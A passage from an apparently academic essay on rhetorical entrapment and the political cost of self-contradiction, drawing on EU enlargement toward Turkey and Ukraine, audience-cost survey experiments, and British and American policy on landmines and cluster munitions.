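The EU's eastern enlargement doesn't fit this conclusion well, because the pressure did not come from voters. According to Schimmelfennig, no member government had to fear losing an election for opposing enlargement, and public support was low and falling. The audience was other governments, the candidates and the Commission. But EU members negotiate constantly, under membership rules they have all signed. A government defending an air strike at the United Nations faces a much looser community, so the success of entrapment in the EU may be weak evidence that it would work at the UN.

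### Turkey

Turkey tried the same approach as the eastern candidates and got much less. In December 2002 EU leaders promised to open membership talks "without delay" if they decided two years later that Turkey met the political criteria. Turkey had already abolished the death penalty, and it then passed a series of reforms. In October 2004 the Commission found that Turkey sufficiently met the criteria. The Turkish prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, argued that a refusal would prove the EU was "a Christian club".

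Turkish leaders wanted talks to start immediately, with no special conditions and with full membership as the only possible outcome. At the Brussels summit of December 2004, the EU agreed to start talks but called them open-ended, and it reserved the right to permanently limit Turkish migration, farm payments and regional aid. Saatçioğlu (2012), in *The EU's "Rhetorical Entrapment" in Enlargement Reconsidered*, concludes that entrapment failed. In this account, the member states bargained over what Turkey would cost them, and no powerful government or EU institution fully took up Turkey's demands, as Germany and the Commission had done for the eastern countries. Some politicians also objected that Turkey was not European. The terms reflected these worries, although Turkey's democratic record had improved.

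Schimmelfennig sees the same summit as a success for entrapment, because governments that disliked Turkish membership still agreed to open talks. The EU's earlier promises help reconcile the two readings. The EU kept its 2002 promise, which was specific and had a date. EU leaders had also said in 1999 that Turkey would join on the same criteria as other candidates, but this left them more room, because they could present the permanent limits as safeguards that might never be used rather than as new criteria.

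After 2004, opponents of Turkey's EU membership had better arguments. In 2009 Cyprus blocked several parts of the negotiations because Turkey did not recognize it as a state, an objection consistent with the EU's own rules. The EU froze the talks in 2018 as Turkey moved away from liberal democracy. Turkey could no longer shame reluctant governments by pointing to its own reforms.

### Eleven vetoes

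In *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024) debated how well Schimmelfennig's theory had aged, and Schimmelfennig replied. One contributor, Ulrich Sedelmeier, tested the theory on eleven formal vetoes against countries trying to join the EU, its predecessor or NATO. If the theory is right, a government should veto a candidate only for reasons that fit the community's norms, unless that government has drifted away from those norms.

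In Sedelmeier's table, three vetoes fit the theory, four contradict it and four are unclear. Greece cast two of the four that contradict it, blocking North Macedonia from NATO in 2008 and from EU membership talks in 2009 over the name "Macedonia", a dispute unrelated to democracy or the duties of membership. Slovenia similarly held up Croatia over a maritime border. France blocked talks with North Macedonia and barely tried to connect its objection to shared norms.

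The Greek case is stronger evidence against the theory than the table suggests. In 1995 Greece promised in writing not to object if its neighbor applied to international organizations under a provisional name. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that Greece had broken this promise by opposing the NATO application. Even after this public ruling, Greece went on blocking its neighbor until the two countries settled the name dispute in 2018. Greek voters cared a great deal about the name, which supports Krebs and Jackson's view that the domestic audience usually matters more.

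Two of the three cases that fit the theory are not examples of restraint either. In these cases, Turkey and Hungary vetoed Sweden's entry into NATO. Sedelmeier counts them as consistent with the theory because both governments had moved away from liberal democracy, and the theory does not predict that shaming will work on such governments. The two cases support the theory's account of when entrapment fails, but do not show that it ever succeeds.

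Schimmelfennig replies that formal vetoes are rare and give a distorted sample. Governments often object informally, and the EU then avoids a vote. A sample of vetoes also leaves out every case in which a government wanted to object but kept quiet, which is where entrapment would have worked. He adds that many of the contrary cases date from before the EU had settled on liberal democracy as its test for members, or from after 2005, when agreement on that test broke down. This history is reasonable, but researchers could use it to explain away almost any failure unless they measure the strength of the norm separately from the vetoes. He suggests repeating his earlier statistical comparison of candidates' democracy scores with the EU's decisions, using data from the last twenty years.

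### Ukraine after 2022

Ukraine applied to join the EU five days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The EU had spent years avoiding any promise of membership. To get the Netherlands to ratify an earlier association agreement, all the member states had approved a text stating that the agreement gave Ukraine no prospect of joining. But in June 2022 they made Ukraine a candidate, and in December 2023 they agreed to open negotiations.

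Antoaneta Dimitrova, another contributor to the 2024 debate, sees President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's argument that Ukraine was fighting for Europe's own values as rhetorical action. EU leaders began to repeat this argument, then cited it as a reason for enlargement. Zelenskyy also pressed individual doubters. After the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, gave a noncommittal speech to Ukraine's parliament, Zelenskyy said he had asked Rutte to state publicly whether the Netherlands saw no place for Ukraine in the EU, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement?* The drivers of the 1990s had given the brakemen the same choice between open opposition and public consent.

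Hungary was harder to shame. Its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, threatened for weeks to veto the opening of negotiations, then left the room while the other leaders made the decision. The Commission had agreed to release €10.2 billion withheld from Hungary over rule-of-law concerns. Dimitrova infers that shaming works only on leaders who gain legitimacy at home from the community's values. In the same debate, Thomas Risse makes a similar point about leaders who neither accept the liberal order nor care about their reputation in it. But he thinks reminders of past commitments may still sway undecided voters and governments.

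Speeches in the European Parliament suggest that the arguments mainly reached members who already favored enlargement. Hunter, Wunsch and Bélanger, in *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse*, coded more than 1,700 statements about enlargement from 2019 to 2024. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, these members supported enlargement more strongly and extended the argument to other candidates, especially Moldova and Georgia. The effect was weakest for Turkey. Sceptics did not change their minds. Members of the radical-right Identity and Democracy group mentioned Ukraine only eight times after June 2022, although the Parliament held several debates on it.

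Hunter and colleagues treat this silence as a way of escaping the trap, but in Schimmelfennig's study silence was the main sign that the trap had worked. Either reading can be right, depending on whether the silent politicians later let the policy through. Silence is a much bigger concession from a government that could have vetoed enlargement than from a party that had no power to block it.

How far the EU has committed itself is also unclear. *Framing wartime enlargement* (Scicluna) finds that EU leaders talk about enlargement far more often than before the invasion but still describe it mostly as a conditional process based on merit. That leaves reluctant governments a respectable reason to delay at every stage. The policy paper *Charting Ukraine's EU Path* (Kosmehl, Schlegel and Stewart, December 2025) calls Ukraine the flagship of EU enlargement but devotes much of its length to how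 Ukraine should engage individual member states.

### Had the governments' interests changed?

The main rival explanation is that governments accepted enlargement because they came to want it. In the 1990s they may have decided that stable neighbors were worth the money. Sedelmeier also points out that accession treaties usually favor existing members, because candidates lose so much if talks fail. A government that expected to pass the costs on to the newcomers had less reason to oppose enlargement, whatever it had said during the Cold War.

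Schimmelfennig answers that incentives and the balance of power changed too little between 1991 and 1998 to explain the new policy, and that the EU opened talks before anyone could calculate the cost of the necessary reforms. This is a good reply to the idea that states favoring enlargement bought off those resisting it, but it is less convincing against the idea that governments accepted the expense to gain security. War had broken out in Yugoslavia in 1991, and in December 1999, months after the war in Kosovo, the EU agreed to extend detailed talks to the five associated countries it had left out.

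The security explanation is even stronger for Ukraine, since the invasion gave every EU government a new reason to care about the country. Dimitrova still considers it insufficient. The EU did not offer Ukraine membership after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and Russian and Chinese influence did not lead it to admit the Western Balkan countries faster. The United States, Britain and Canada armed Ukraine without offering it a place in any union. These comparisons show that governments could have responded to Russia in other ways, but not that arguments about values made the difference, because none of the earlier threats was as serious as a full-scale invasion.

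Other scholars doubt that the explanations can be separated neatly. Terzi and Gürkan's *Narrating Europe's future history through collective memory and emotions* explains the 2022 decisions by emotions and shared memories. Giselle Bosse argues that both geopolitics and values can help or hinder enlargement. In his 2024 reply, Schimmelfennig himself describes a new, "geopolitical" phase, in which the EU favors countries that resist Russian control and pays less attention to their domestic reforms. He still regards this as community building, because membership is not an efficient answer to a military threat.

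Cases where a government's interests conflict with its earlier words are more informative. Poland was among Ukraine's loudest supporters in 2022, but Polish farmers protested against cheap Ukrainian grain, and in September 2023 Poland, Hungary and Slovakia banned imports of it. Dimitrova believes that Polish politicians remained sensitive to their earlier appeals on Ukraine's behalf, but if so, this was not enough to prevent the ban.

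## What does it cost a government to contradict itself?

Poland's government lost its parliamentary majority a month after its grain ban contradicted its support for Ukraine. Polish voters had many other reasons to turn against a party that had governed for eight years, so the election doesn't show how much the contradiction hurt the government. Most real cases have this problem. They are also a biased sample, because leaders mostly avoid contradictions they don't expect to survive.

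Several groups could make a government suffer for contradicting itself. Voters can remove it, legislators can hold up funding, courts can order compensation, and allies can refuse bases or troops. Rivals can stop believing what it says, or use its justifications for their own attacks. Researchers have studied voters, mostly American ones, far more closely than the other groups.

### Audience costs

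The political scientist James Fearon gave the idea its standard form in 1994, when he tried to explain how a government can make a rival believe its threats even though bluffing is easy. In his model, two states in a dispute repeatedly choose whether to attack, back down or let the crisis continue. The longer a leader stands firm in public, the more the public at home will punish a retreat, and this punishment is called the audience cost. After a while both leaders may have so much to lose by retreating that they would rather fight. A rival who sees that a leader has reached this point has a reason to give way first. Fearon expected democracies to make more believable threats, since their leaders are easier to punish.

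Audience costs push a leader toward war, whereas a legal justification is supposed to hold a leader back. Fearon's mechanism applies to legal justifications only if the public dislikes inconsistency itself. If the public dislikes weakness instead, it may not punish a leader who turns out to be more warlike than promised.

### Broken threats and broken promises

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence, with experiments in opinion surveys. More than a thousand American adults read about a president's response to one foreign country invading another. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In others, the president threatened to push the invaders back, sometimes adding a display or limited use of force, but then backed down. The president did not push the invaders out in any version, so Tomz could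 attribute the difference in approval, a penalty of 16 percentage points, to the empty threat. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motives and strength, as well as the American interests at stake, and found a penalty across a wide range of conditions.

In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) added the case that matters most for legal justifications, a president who promises to stay out and then sends troops. They recruited 2,226 Americans online and kept as close as possible to Tomz's scenario. They also told some respondents that the president had changed course because of new information about American interests, and that military experts agreed with the change. The table shows the share of respondents who approved of the president.

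| What the president first said | No troops sent | Troops sent |
|---|---|---|
| The United States would stay out | 51% | 41%, or 51% with new information |
| The United States would send troops if the attack continued | 29%, or 65% with new information | 53% |

Levy and colleagues compare presidents who took the same action but had made different commitments beforehand. By that measure, backing out of a threat lost a president 22 points, and going to war after promising to stay out lost 12. The public therefore seems to dislike both kinds of inconsistency, but empty threats more.

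In this experiment, a president who had already promised not to fight got 51 percent approval for keeping the promise and 41 percent for breaking it without explanation. When new information explained the change, approval was 51 percent whether the president kept the promise or broke it.

Governments that want to attack again can usually say that the facts have changed, and they often control the intelligence that would show whether this is true. In their experiment, Levy and colleagues made this argument easier for the president by telling respondents as a fact that new information had arrived. Real voters would hear that claim from the president, and might also hear an opposition leader call it an invention.

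Even when the president gave no explanation, respondents tended to supply one. They were 8 points more likely to think that the president had learned something new when troops went in than when the president backed down. Levy and colleagues also suspect that many people understood the promise as "we will stay out for now". A legal justification can be read the same way. If a government says it struck because an attack was hours away, listeners may take this as a justification for that strike and not as a promise about the next one.

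*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a replication, run in July and August 2021, that casts doubt on whether the public penalizes a president for breaking a promise to stay out of a conflict. Respondents again punished an empty threat, but they were no less supportive of a president who used force after promising to stay out than of one who had been consistent. American troops were leaving Afghanistan that summer, which may have affected the answers. Since the two experiments disagree, a fair guess is that breaking such a promise without explanation lowers support by between 0 and 12 points.

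Leaders can also weaken a promise before they break it. Levy and colleagues describe how Abraham Lincoln promised in 1861 that there would be no invasion of the South. In late April, after the attack on Fort Sumter, he wrote that he did not intend to invade Virginia "as I understand the word invasion". Two months later he met with his commanders to authorize an offensive at Manassas Junction, in Virginia.

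### What are the voters punishing?

In Tomz's survey, 72 percent of respondents said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another. But people are not always good at explaining their own reactions, and later researchers have proposed other causes.

Some people object to the threat itself. Tomz compared a president who threatened and retreated with one who never threatened, so the 16 points could include dislike of both the threat and the retreat. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call the penalty for making the threat a belligerence cost and designed an experiment to separate it from the penalty for inconsistency. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the penalty varies considerably with the leader's constituency.

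In Levy and colleagues' figures, 53 percent approved of a president who threatened and then fought, and 51 percent approved of one who stayed out, which suggests little, if any, belligerence cost on average. But hawks' approval of the war and doves' disapproval could offset each other in that average. A government whose supporters are mostly hawks may lose very little of their support by going further than its own legal argument allows.

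Another possibility is that voters punish failure. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) attributes most of the measured penalty to "incompetence costs", the approval a leader loses by not getting the outcome people wanted. When respondents read that the president backed down, they may also conclude that the invader will win and mark the president down for losing, which the researcher then records as a dislike of inconsistency. In *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019), the same researchers say that earlier work overestimates audience costs.

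If they are right, the political damage from contradicting a legal argument depends largely on how the second attack goes. Voters would have little reason to care what the government had said about the first attack if the second succeeded quickly, but a long war would give the government's opponents a reason to look up its old speeches.

### From a survey to a decision

These experiments show that people react when they read a promise and its breach a few sentences apart. Outside a survey, years may separate the two, and somebody has to remind the public what the government said. Levy and colleagues also left out casualties and the result of the fighting, which real voters would know. Their respondents were younger than American adults overall (86 percent were under 44, compared with 44 percent of adults), though results within subgroups were similar.

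A fall in approval also has to be weighed against whatever the leader gains by acting. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) note that Tomz showed audience costs exist, but not how they compare with the political penalty for going to war. They therefore measured approval for every outcome of a crisis, including war. They also studied how cues from political parties affect the public's reaction. Legislators can use such cues to raise or lower the penalty even if they never vote on the war.

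A 12-point penalty for contradiction will not restrain a president who expects to lose 20 points by letting a rival finish a nuclear weapons plant.

In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) use disputes between states, rather than surveys, to estimate audience costs. They model repeated crises and calculate how large each country's audience costs would have to be to explain its behavior. They can therefore produce an estimate for each autocracy without assuming that its leaders have nothing to fear at home. They find that higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, because a leader for whom retreat would be too damaging can force the other side to back down. The estimates depend on the accuracy of the model, and they concern threats, not legal reasons. But they do show that a government can benefit from being unable to change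 course.

### Charges of hypocrisy

A government that contradicts itself may keep its voters' approval but make its criticism of other states easier to rebut. In May 2021 Belarus forced a Ryanair flight to land in Minsk and arrested a dissident on board. When the United States and the EU condemned this, Russia's foreign ministry recalled that in 2013 the Bolivian president's plane had been forced to land in Vienna because of a false report that Edward Snowden was on it.

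Chow and Levin (2024) summarize their research on this kind of reply, known as whataboutism, in *6+1 Questions*. They surveyed 2,452 Americans in 2021 and another 3,200 in early 2022. Reminding respondents of similar American conduct made them less willing to criticize or penalize the country that gave the reply. To the researchers' surprise, the reply worked equally well whether it came from a friendly or a hostile government. It worked less well when the American misdeed was long past or very different. Rebuttals by American officials did not remove the effect.

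A government that contradicts itself in this way loses some of its ability to enforce a rule against others. If it has stretched the right of self-defense, its own citizens may be less willing to support sanctions when a rival does the same. The more often a state organizes sanctions, the more serious this loss could be. However, Chow and Levin measured opinions about punishment, and governments sometimes impose sanctions that their voters don't much like.

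Criticism from abroad seems less effective at changing what people want their own government to do. *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?* describes an experiment in which praise from other countries increased support for joining a hypothetical treaty against explosive weapons, but shaming did not. A rebuke at the United Nations may therefore work only if someone at home takes it up, which fits Krebs and Jackson's emphasis on domestic audiences.

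### Does it help to have a legal argument?

If legality did not affect anyone's opinion, a government would lose nothing if its legal argument failed. Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, tested this by describing foreign governments accused of military aggression or human rights abuses and asking people whether they would support punishing those governments. The respondents were members of the American public and foreign policy professionals recruited through LinkedIn from around the world.

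Morse and Pratt compared three defenses a government could give: denying the facts, rejecting the law or the institutions behind it as illegitimate, and arguing that special circumstances made the law inapplicable. Denials and claims of special circumstances reduced support for punishment, but rejecting the law or its institutions had no significant effect. Some respondents also read a reply from an international organization, which fully cancelled the effect of a denial but only partly cancelled the effect of a claim of special circumstances.

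These results help a government that wants to depart from a justification it gave earlier. It can keep the rule it relied on and argue that the new case is different, for instance because the enemy is about to move its weapons underground. Rejecting the rule would gain it nothing with these audiences. International organizations find the argument that the new case is different the hardest defense to answer, and the government's earlier statement does little to block it unless that statement was specific enough to cover the new case.

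The professionals, who are the closest this research comes to officials of an allied state, responded much like the American public. There are signs that officials from richer and poorer countries respond differently, which could make it hard to keep a broad coalition behind a punishment. But Morse and Pratt presented accusations that a government had broken the law. They did not test whether people punish a government more when it has also contradicted its earlier statements.

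Citizens judge their government on more than legality. Morse and Pratt's earlier draft paper, *Strategies of Contestation* (2022), divides a government's image into morality, performance, lawfulness and allegiance. A leader who appears to have broken the law may therefore make up for it by appearing to perform well or to be loyal to the country.

Courts impose a different kind of penalty. Morse and Pratt's example is the secret detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Poland for its part in the program and ordered it to compensate victims. The United States, which ran the program, faced few direct consequences from international courts, though foreign support for its war on terror fell sharply and its policy later moved back toward compliance. Courts rule on whether an act was lawful, so a government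 that contradicts itself without breaking the law has little to fear from them. On questions of war, most states also cannot be sued at the International Court of Justice without their consent.

### Talk without belief

Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two American law professors, make the most thorough argument that legal talk does not limit states. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), they assume that states rationally pursue only their own interests and have no preference for obeying international law, then ask why such states would talk about law at all.

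They treat legal rhetoric as cheap talk, meaning statements that a speaker loses nothing by making and is not bound by. Only some states are patient enough to keep cooperating when cheating would bring a short-term gain, but every state wants to be seen as patient. A government that admitted it had attacked simply because it could would sound like a bad partner, so all governments give legal reasons instead.

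Suppose that 60 percent of states are reliable, and that a partner gains 10 by cooperating with a reliable state and loses 10 by cooperating with an unreliable one. If every state gives legal reasons, the partner can't use them to tell which states are reliable. It expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so it cooperates. If a state openly says that it takes whatever it wants, the partner assumes that it is unreliable, expects to lose 10 and refuses to cooperate. Both kinds of state therefore give legal reasons, even though neither cares about law.

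This is also a reply to Elster, who thought that selfish people would have no reason to sound principled unless some people were sincere. Goldsmith and Posner's account requires only that some states be reliable, and these states may be reliable purely out of self-interest.

The argument poses a problem for rhetorical entrapment. If the partner learned nothing from the state's first legal reason, it also learns nothing when the state drops that reason. The second attack may alarm the partner, but it would have been just as alarming if the state had never explained the first.

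Goldsmith and Posner do think talk has one use, which is to help states coordinate. States that want to cooperate may still need to agree on which acts count as cooperation and which count as cheating. For example, two rivals might both say that a strike on a working reactor counts as cheating. If one of them later carries out such a strike, the other can tell that cooperation is over and won't mistake the attack for a misunderstanding. Once states have settled what an act means, a later contradiction is more informative, even between states with no respect for law.

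### A reputation for keeping the rules

Andrew Guzman, another American law professor, accepts the assumption that states are rational and selfish but rejects the conclusion. In *Reputation and International Law* (2006), he argues that a state with a record of compliance can make more believable promises, and so can get more in return for them. Such a state has a selfish reason to comply even when breaking a rule would bring an immediate gain. *The Promise of International Law*, a review he published the same year, makes the same case against Goldsmith and Posner's book.

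In Guzman's model, the damage a violation does to a state's reputation depends on what other states expected. Suppose they expect a state with a good reputation to obey a rule if the burden of obeying is 10 or less, and a state with a bad reputation to obey only if it is 4 or less. (The numbers are again invented.) If the burden is 7, a violation by the well-regarded state surprises others and damages its reputation, while a violation by the other state surprises nobody. If the burden is 12, everyone expects both states to break the rule, and neither loses any reputation by breaking it.

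By the same logic, states cannot earn a good reputation by keeping promises they have no reason to break. Guzman's example is a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other, which would improve neither state's reputation. Similarly, a government gets no credit for keeping to a narrow interpretation of self-defense when it has no wish to attack anyone.

Guzman concedes a great deal about the use of force in this reply. When everyone agrees that a state faces a grave danger, others will expect it to break the rule and will not think much worse of it afterward. Guzman assumes that observers know what is at stake for the state. If they don't, the government has a reason to exaggerate the danger, because a violation that looks unavoidable does less damage to its reputation. He acknowledges that other interests overwhelm law more often in national security than in trade,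 and claims only that reputation affects decisions when the other reasons for and against an act are nearly balanced.

Goldsmith and Posner had also objected that a state has several reputations rather than one. They took this point from Downs and Jones (2002). *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* argues that a broken agreement is evidence only about other agreements that become harder or easier to keep for the same reasons, and that the state values no more than the one it broke. Similarly, a homeowner who learns that a trusted teenage neighbor can't build a website won't hire him to teach programming, but will still let him look after the house.

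On this view, a government that stretches the right of self-defense reveals very little to its trading partners about its reliability, because the pressures that lead to an air strike have nothing to do with tariffs. It may not reveal much to its closest allies either, if they believe that it values the alliance more than the rule. Downs and Jones think that this protects powerful states most, since they are usually at the center of the relationships that others expect them to value. New states and governments that break sharply with the past have less protection, because they have no long record to offset a single violation.

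Guzman answers that having separate reputations in different areas makes the effect uneven, not weaker overall. If only a state's conduct in trade affects its reputation in trade, each violation there counts for more, and a state that expects to gain from future trade deals will be especially careful. This is a good answer for trade, where countries regularly exchange concessions. For the use of force, it works only if a state can gain something when others trust its restraint, such as neighbors who feel less need to arm or allies willing to lend their bases.

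Guzman's theory is about whether a state complies with the law, not whether it agrees with its own earlier arguments. Israel's 2007 raid on Syria was consistent with what Begin had said in 1981, but that did not make it lawful. A state can also change its argument without contradicting any rule, for example by defending one strike as a response to an imminent attack and a second as part of a war that the Security Council has authorized. A contradiction therefore damages a state's reputation for compliance mainly when the earlier argument correctly stated a legal limit that the later act exceeds.

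### When the cost is large

The wording of the original reason matters considerably. Listeners may take "we will stay out" to mean "for now", and they accept many claims that a new case is special. Such a claim is harder to make when the government has already named the conditions for using force and said that nothing less would justify it. Likewise, the EU's promise to Turkey with a specific date held up better than its general assurances.

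Opponents at home put the old statement next to the new act, as the survey designers did for their respondents. They can also challenge the government's claim that the facts have changed. Some invented probabilities, applied to Levy and colleagues' 12-point penalty, show how much this could matter. If voters have a 50 percent chance of hearing about the contradiction, and the government's explanation has a 50 percent chance of failing, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 × 12 = 3 points. With an active opposition and a clearly worded promise, the chances might be 90 and 80 percent, and the expected loss nearly 9 points. Governments that control the press can keep the expected loss close to zero.

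Partners can penalize a government for contradicting itself much sooner than voters can. A state that needs another country's airfields has to persuade officials there, who may have to defend their decision to their own parliament and courts. If the state's new legal argument contradicts its old one, the decision is harder to defend, and the officials can refuse, as some American allies did over Iran in 2026. The refusal may have other motives, and officials who never wanted to help may use the contradiction as an excuse. But a refusal deprives the state of the airfields before it attacks, whereas a drop in approval comes afterward and may fade by the next election. A state that can reach its target alone doesn't have this problem, and one that acts in secret avoids it until someone finds out.

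## Did public commitments on landmines and cluster munitions last?

If the wording of a promise affects how hard it is to break, two weapons treaties should be hard to abandon. Members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions uses the same phrase to ban shells, bombs and rockets that scatter small bomblets, some of which fail to explode at first and kill people years later. Most European governments joined when they saw little risk of a large war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several decided they needed such weapons again.

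Britain and the United States are better cases for studying entrapment than governments that never wanted the weapons, because both tried to keep some of their landmines or cluster munitions.

### How Britain lost the weapons it meant to keep

British forces dropped cluster bombs during the Kosovo war in 1999 and fired about 2,000 cluster shells around Basra in 2003. When Norway began talks on a ban in early 2007, Britain took part but hoped to exempt its newer cluster munitions. In *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016), the political scientist Margarita Petrova divides what followed into a coercive stage, in which campaigners used officials' own words against them, and a later stage of compromise and praise, which she calls normative enticement.

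The coercive stage began in Oslo in February 2007, when Britain and 45 other governments agreed to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". The wording seemed to suit the British because it implied that some cluster munitions did not cause such harm. A month later the British defense secretary, Des Browne, withdrew the older "dumb" types but kept an artillery shell and a helicopter rocket. The shell's bomblets, known as M85s, had a backup fuze that was supposed to destroy any that failed to explode on impact.

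This defense relied on the principle that weapons leaving many live bomblets behind are unacceptable, and on the claim that the M85 left very few. Campaigners accepted the principle but disputed the claim. Israel had fired M85s into southern Lebanon in 2006, so researchers working with the charity Norwegian People's Aid looked there for unexploded ones. They reported failure rates of 5 to 10 percent, compared with the roughly 1 percent that tests had suggested. By the government's own standard, the shell now seemed to warrant a ban.

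The government's position on the helicopter rocket was easier to criticize, because it had listed the rocket as a cluster munition in 2006 but said in July 2007 that it was not one. Shortly before the final negotiations in Dublin in May 2008, several retired British commanders wrote to *The Times* in favor of a ban, which made it harder to argue that the army needed these weapons. On 28 May the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would give up both weapons. More than a hundred governments adopted the treaty two days later.

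Embarrassment might have made Britain stop objecting to the cluster munitions treaty, but Britain also became one of its advocates, which Petrova explains by enticement. Negotiators let members fight alongside allies that still use cluster munitions, which mattered to Britain because the United States was one of them. They also exempted certain weapons with fewer than ten bomblets, each able to find a single target, and gave members eight years to destroy their stocks. Campaigners then praised Britain for making a strong treaty possible, so a government they had criticized for a year could present itself as a leader. *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova 2019) describes how the bans on landmines and cluster munitions spread quickly from government to government even though the United States, Russia and China opposed them.

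The British case comes closer than most to showing that a public justification can bind a state. The Ministry of Defence owned these weapons, had used them recently and wanted to keep them, but the government gave them up after its public reason for keeping them collapsed. However, the clause on joint operations was a concession Britain had bargained for, so embarrassment does not fully explain the decision. Britain also faced no enemy against which it urgently needed the shells.

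In one case, officials seem to have worried more about being seen to contradict themselves than about the contradiction itself. According to an American diplomatic cable from May 2009, later published by WikiLeaks, a British official suggested delaying a deal to store American cluster munitions temporarily on British territory until Parliament had dealt with the treaty. The Foreign Office denied misleading Parliament.

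The commitment has nevertheless lasted. Parliament made using or possessing cluster munitions a crime in 2010, and by the end of 2013 the armed forces had destroyed about 190,000 of them. When the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, pointed out that Britain belonged to a treaty prohibiting them. Fear of contradiction had helped to produce the decision in 2008, but by 2023 Britain had no cluster munitions left to send, which would have restrained even a government without that fear.

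### How the United States accepted most of a ban it never signed

The United States did not join either treaty, so campaigners had only its own statements to use against it. Bower, in *Entrapping Gulliver*, argues that these were enough to change American mine policy substantially over 25 years. Campaigners and sympathetic politicians drew officials into a debate about the harm mines do to civilians. Each administration tried to quiet its critics by accepting a little more of their description of the problem, while refusing to join the mine treaty.

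President Bill Clinton accepted the goal of eliminating antipersonnel mines in 1994, when he asked the UN General Assembly to work toward it. In 1996 he gave up most "dumb" mines, which can stay live for decades, but kept "smart" ones, which destroy or deactivate themselves. He also made an exception for Korea. Because he had justified the distinction by the harm to civilians, campaigners could reply that smart mines, while live, are also set off by soldiers and civilians alike.

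In September 1997 Clinton declined to sign the Mine Ban Treaty, mainly because of the role of mines in defending South Korea. But his administration promised to look for alternatives, and said in 1998 that it would join by 2006 if it found suitable ones. This gave critics a deadline and made military necessity a technical problem that research might solve, so officials who still defended mines had to explain why the research had not succeeded. Issues in Science and Technology's *Time to Sign the Mine Ban Treaty* responded to the Korean argument and argued that the refusal was damaging American leadership.

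In 2004, George W. Bush's administration abandoned the goal of joining the Mine Ban Treaty, but in the same announcement it promised to stop using all long-lived mines, including anti-vehicle mines, after 2010. It was hard to retreat from the treaty without offering its supporters something.

In November 2009 a State Department spokesman said that Barack Obama's administration had reviewed its landmine policy and would keep it. After campaigners and Senator Patrick Leahy protested, the department said that the review was still going on. The next year 68 senators, one more than the number needed to approve a treaty, wrote to Obama in support of the review and of overcoming any obstacles to joining the Mine Ban Treaty.

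On 27 June 2014 the administration announced that it would not produce or acquire any more antipersonnel mines, which officials described as an interim step. An article on the legal website Just Security called for the final step to be a ban on all use, faster destruction of the stockpile, and submission of the treaty to the Senate. In September the administration banned use everywhere except Korea and promised to destroy the mines it did not need there. This met part of the article's demand within three months, although the administration may already have planned it.

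Bower also explains how public statements affected what the armed forces could do. Promises to find alternatives to antipersonnel mines led to research programs, and then to changes in doctrine, tactics and purchasing. Officers who had trained without the mines and had no budget for new ones had fewer reasons to defend them.

The United States may have given up little that it wanted. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), it used such mines in only a single incident in the years after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002. Its wars after 2001 were mostly against insurgents, and buried explosives often endangered its own patrols. But General Martin Dempsey, the country's most senior officer, told Congress in March 2014 that mines were an important tool. Military leaders evidently still wanted the option, even if they had no particular use in mind.

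The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, describes a less orderly history than Bower does. It counts seven American landmine policies since 1996 and finds small advances and steps backward in each. The executive branch made all seven, so a later president could cancel any of them without asking the Senate or notifying another country.

### When governments wanted the weapons back

Donald Trump's first administration canceled Obama's landmine policy in January 2020. Joe Biden largely restored it in June 2022, and Trump's second administration reversed it again. By then, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also changed what several European governments wanted.

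| Date | What the government did | Main reason it gave | What it did about its earlier commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | The United States again allowed smart mines outside Korea | Possible war with a major power | Openly replaced the policy |
| July 2023 | The United States announced cluster shells for Ukraine | Ukraine was short of ordinary shells | Waived a limit in American law |
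| November–December 2024 | The United States announced antipersonnel mines for Ukraine | Russian infantry assaults | Claimed a limited exception |
| March 2025 | Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty | The threat from Russia | Used the treaty's exit procedure |
| July 2025 | Ukraine declared the Mine Ban Treaty suspended | Russia's mass use of mines | Claimed an exception that other members rejected |
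| December 2025 | The United States removed the geographic limits on its mines | Military need | Openly rescinded the policy |
| December 2025–February 2026 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty | The threat from Russia | Used the treaty's exit procedure |

In March 2022, the American ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that Russia was bringing weapons into Ukraine, including cluster munitions, that had "no place on the battlefield". The US mission later amended the transcript. On 7 July 2023, the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine cluster artillery shells. Some governments still criticized the decision, but only indirectly, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Dissecting the Debate on Cluster Munitions* (2023). The United States, Ukraine and Russia did not belong to the treaty.

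Congress had barred the transfer of cluster munitions that leave more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded, but Biden sent them to Ukraine under a waiver for vital national interests. Officials said that the American shells failed less than 2.35 percent of the time and Russian ones 30 percent or more. They also got Ukraine to promise in writing not to use the shells in populated urban areas. The administration still judged these weapons by failure rates and civilian harm, as campaigners had wanted, but it now used those standards to defend a transfer.

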